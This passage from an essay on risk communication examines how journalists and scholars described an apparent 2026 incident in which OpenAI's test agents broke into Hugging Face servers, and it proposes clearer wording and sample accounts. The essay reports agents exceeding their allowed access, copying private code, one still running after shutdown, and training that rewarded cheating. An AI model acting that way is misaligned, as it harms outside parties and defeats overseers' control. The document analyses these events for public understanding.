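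Hobbhahn's definition of "rogue" fits the facts well, but someone reading a headline sees the word without the definition. In an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni use the term "strategic polysemy" for the double meaning of words such as "agent" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical sense and a broader everyday one. "Rogue" can work this way too. A less careful speaker could use it to alarm people and then, if challenged, say that he only meant "unintended".

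### Is there nothing to worry about?

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) tried to calm his readers by explaining the mechanism. In *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, he wrote that a language model on its own "cannot break into anything", because it only generates tokens. To attack a computer, it needs a control program, known as a harness, that prompts it for a plan and runs the code it writes. In Newport's account, the model came up with a "quirky (but rational)" plan, the harness carried it out, and OpenAI had been too sloppy to prevent it. He told readers who don't work in cybersecurity that "there's not much to personally worry about here."

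Newport's explanation is accurate and useful. It shows readers that engineers can limit what the harness is able to reach. It also makes the agents' skill less mysterious, because OpenAI was testing them on hacking. But it is no reason for calm, because a model that can't do harm on its own can do harm once people build it into a system that acts, as an engine can once it is in a car. Newport calls the idea that a language model might develop malicious intent "nonsensical". A reader could agree with him and still miss that the break-in happened without any malice.

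OpenAI's sloppiness is a better reason for calm only if other companies are more careful, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests. Haggstrom says Anthropic knew of three cases, the earliest in April. Either the companies are all careless or these systems are hard to contain, and neither explanation is very reassuring.

Most people didn't have to do anything about this break-in. But more than 18 million developers use Hugging Face, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so tampering with its models could have affected many people who had never heard of the company. Hobbhahn thinks OpenAI was lucky that its agents got into another AI company and didn't harm ordinary people.

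### Does talk of rogue agents protect the company?

Nguyen and her colleagues object to words like "rogue" and "misaligned" because such words might help OpenAI. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident, and Nguyen and her colleagues argue that investigators who start with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it." The blame falls on a strange new technology if the agents escaped, but on someone's decision if OpenAI restarted its tests two days after an alert.

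The verb "blamed" in NPR's headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* suggests the same suspicion. Brookings makes the general point that responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed that system.

The dates support Nguyen and colleagues' complaint, as does a *Financial Times* report, cited by Newport, that OpenAI had been warned that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". After the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and control software it uses for ChatGPT could make its model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. That fits Nguyen and colleagues' claim that there is no evidence the agents were impossible to control.

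But they also write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". A reader could take this to mean that somebody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, or that the incident was like any other server misconfiguration. OpenAI says that "no human directed" the agents' actions, and its critics haven't produced evidence that anyone did. Salvaggio, who dislikes the word "rogue" as much as they do, accepts that nobody ordered the attack and prefers the term "off leash". The comparison works well because the owner of a loose dog is responsible if it bites someone, but preventing another incident also requires understanding how the agents behave.

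OpenAI's training illustrates why an investigator needs to explain both how a model behaves and what its developers did. The company found that it had sometimes rewarded its agents for cheating, which may have made them more likely to cheat again.

It isn't clear how much word choice affects blame. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording had little effect on whom people held responsible, but the experiment surveyed ordinary readers, not investigators facing a company's lawyers.

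In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) thinks the wording could also lead to the wrong laws. She argues that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement", because it presents a failure of containment as proof of the models' power. (She doesn't think OpenAI staged the break-in, an idea that someone suggested to Platformer and that Platformer called "ridiculous".) The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick says that such a kill switch would address overly powerful machines, but that the problem was a company cutting corners. She prefers compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing and clear liability for harm.

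Her measures would deal with more of what went wrong. But nine days after OpenAI had confirmed that its models were responsible, it found a model still running, so a rule about shutting systems down might have helped too.

### Finding out what readers need to know

These writers all chose what to tell the public based on their own view of the incident. In the 1990s, researchers developed a method that starts with the audience instead. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) argued that a message should focus on what people need to know but don't already. They complained that communicators usually ask experts what the public should hear, then blame the public when the message fails.

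A mental model is someone's working picture of how a thing happens, and it can combine facts, mistakes and value judgements. The method has five steps:

1. **Map what experts know.** Specialists draw a diagram of the factors that lead to harm, with arrows showing which affects which.
2. **Interview the public.** Researchers ask open questions and let people explain the danger in their own words.
3. **Find the gaps that matter.** They compare the interviews with the diagram, survey more people to see how common each misunderstanding is, and pick out the ones that could change a decision.
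4. **Write the message.** It fills those gaps and builds on what people already understand.
5. **Test it.** Readers say whatever comes into their heads as they read, and the researchers revise the text and try again.

Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe how this worked for radon in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Interviewers found that people thought of radon as a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, but a homeowner can readily fix the problem. Someone who thinks her house is permanently contaminated may see no point in testing it. One sentence about repairs could correct that mistake, whereas a leaflet about radioactive decay wouldn't.

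The interviews can also show where the experts are wrong. In Kenya, specialists wanted poultry farmers to dip carcasses in disinfectant to reduce food poisoning. They hadn't realised that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals and so didn't want disinfected chicken. So the method is a form of dialogue, though the researchers still write the message.

People have used the mental models approach much more often than they have tested it. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found over 100 studies, but only 12 had compared a finished message with an alternative. All 12 found some benefit, most often in what people knew. However, only five reported assigning people to messages at random, and only four tested the message on the people it was meant for. At least one of the method's inventors worked on each of the seven American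 studies. The results are promising, but independent researchers should repeat the tests.

For the Hugging Face incident, the experts' diagram might run from the task OpenAI set, through the training, safeguards, access and monitoring, to the damage. The message's contents would then depend on what the reader has to decide. A voter considering new rules for AI companies needs to know about the missed warnings. An office manager deciding whether to give an agent access to company files needs to know that it may use that access in ways nobody asked for. Neither needs to know which software flaws the agents used.

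Interviews would probably reveal some confusion about minds. Many people think that a mind makes AI more dangerous, so some may suppose that the break-in proves the agents had minds, and others that a machine without a mind couldn't have done it. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have published interviews that could confirm it. Researchers have begun to use ideas from the method elsewhere in AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health information from chatbots, borrows the method's ideas that a warning should explain how the risk arises and fit the decision a person faces.

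The method assumes that experts' picture of the danger is more accurate than the public's. This is reasonable for the incident, because specialists with very different opinions accept most of the same facts. The method would be harder to use for explaining the chance of a catastrophe, since Hubinger and Narayanan would draw different diagrams.

### Which words would help?

Nanna Inie, Zukerman and Emily Bender proposed a plainer vocabulary in 2026 to remove human-like language from descriptions of AI, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. They sort human-like descriptions into eight categories, including words for thinking, emotion, communication and human roles such as "tutor". They replace "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" and "answer" with "output". They also describe people, rather than the machine,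 as acting, so "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT".

That last change works well when someone is using a system for a purpose. Applied to the incident, it would produce the false sentence "OpenAI's staff used the system to break into Hugging Face". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) also recommends describing what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". But the catastrophe warning is partly about systems that are good at things nobody wants them to do, and describing only what systems are good for would leave those abilities out.

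Bender and Inie also recall a more helpful suggestion, made by the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976. He complained that programmers named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that it understood something. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Writers can test a sentence about AI by replacing its verb in the same way. "The agents wanted to be free" becomes "The agents G0034 to be free", which gives readers nothing to check, because the claim depended entirely on the word "wanted". "The agents copied four code repositories" has no such verb, and investigators can check it against the servers' records.

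Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, noted that scientifically precise substitutes for words like "believes" often make prose clumsy and hard to follow. They suggested saying that a chatbot plays a character. Suppose a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the champions. They would say that it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person from 2018. A writer can then say that the character believes France are the champions without claiming that the model believes anything.

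This vocabulary can also describe danger. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money to a real bank account, it is little comfort that the chatbot was only playing a part. They worried that a model connected to tools that let it act might play the hostile AI of science fiction, which appears many times in its training text.

Role-play may describe today's agents less well, though. Shanahan and colleagues concentrated on models that had only learned to predict text, and said it was unclear how far the idea would still apply after further training with rewards. OpenAI's agents had a lot of that training. The idea that they were playing hackers might explain the excited tone of some of their messages, but the rewards for cheating probably do more to explain why they kept going. The word "playing" could also make readers think the break-in was a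 pretence.

The table applies each approach to the break-in. The sentences are invented examples.

| Approach | Possible sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic headline | The AI decided to escape and attack another company. | It gives the agents a motive they didn't need. |
| Plain vocabulary | OpenAI ran an automated system whose output included commands that copied Hugging Face's data. | It sounds like an ordinary software fault. |
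| Role-play | The model played a hacker looking for answers, and its commands were real. | It may not fit a model trained with rewards. |
| Observable behaviour | The agents broke into Hugging Face while searching for answers to a test. | It doesn't mention who was responsible. |

The last approach seems the best starting point because its weakness is the easiest to fix with another sentence. It also follows a rule in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that descriptions shouldn't use a system's observed behaviour to make claims about its mind without adequate evidence. "Searching for answers" does suggest a goal, but only in the sense of behavioural agency, which a chess program also has.

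### Three accounts of the same break-in

A useful account of an AI incident should cover four things: the mechanism, the system's behaviour, the responsibility of the people involved, and what remains uncertain. The first of these three sample accounts mystifies the incident:

> OpenAI had locked its newest minds in a digital cell. In July they broke out. Hundreds of them plotted in secret, outwitted their makers and attacked another company. Nobody knows what they wanted, or what they will do next.

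The second dismisses it:

> OpenAI told a text predictor to solve hacking puzzles, and it produced hacking. It has no mind, no goals and no idea what Hugging Face is. Engineers had turned down the safety settings, so anyone would expect this. It embarrassed one company, and nobody else needs to think about it.

The third tries to do neither:

> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computers. An agent is a program that predicts text, connected to software that carries out the commands it writes. OpenAI had trained its agents by rewarding success and sometimes rewarded cheating by mistake. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, while searching for answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Nobody told them to do this, and they didn't need feelings or a grudge to do it. OpenAI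 had reduced its usual safeguards and left some of its monitoring off. Its staff saw warning signs in May, restarted the tests after an alert in July, and found the last of the models still running on 29 July. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators did not assess how well its safeguards worked. Specialists disagree about whether future systems could do something like this on a scale that people could not stop.

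| Account | Mechanism | Behaviour | Human responsibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystifying | Missing | Includes the break-in, but not the search for answers | OpenAI appears only as a victim | Used to frighten people |
| Dismissive | Mentions text prediction, but not the tools or the rewards | Leaves out the break-in and the damage | Mentions the safety settings, but not the missed warnings | Missing |
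| Third | Prediction, tools and rewards | What the agents did, why, and how far they got | Safeguards, monitoring and delay | Gaps in the evidence, and disagreement about the future |

The third account is only an illustration, and nobody has tested its effect on readers. They might remember the 41 servers and forget that OpenAI restarted the tests, or they might stop before the last paragraph. The account is also about three times as long as the others, which would put some people off.

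In a small first test, a dozen people could read the account aloud, say what they were thinking, and then answer a few questions. Did anyone tell the agents to attack Hugging Face? Who could have stopped them sooner? Does the break-in show that the agents had feelings? A larger study could randomly assign each reader one of the three accounts, ask the same questions, and also ask how worried they were. The best account would be the one that led the most people to the right answers, whether it left them calmer or more alarmed.

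A headline has no room for all four points, but it can cover the behaviour and the responsibility in a dozen words, as in "OpenAI's test agents broke into another company after staff missed warning signs". The article can then cover the mechanism and the uncertainty.
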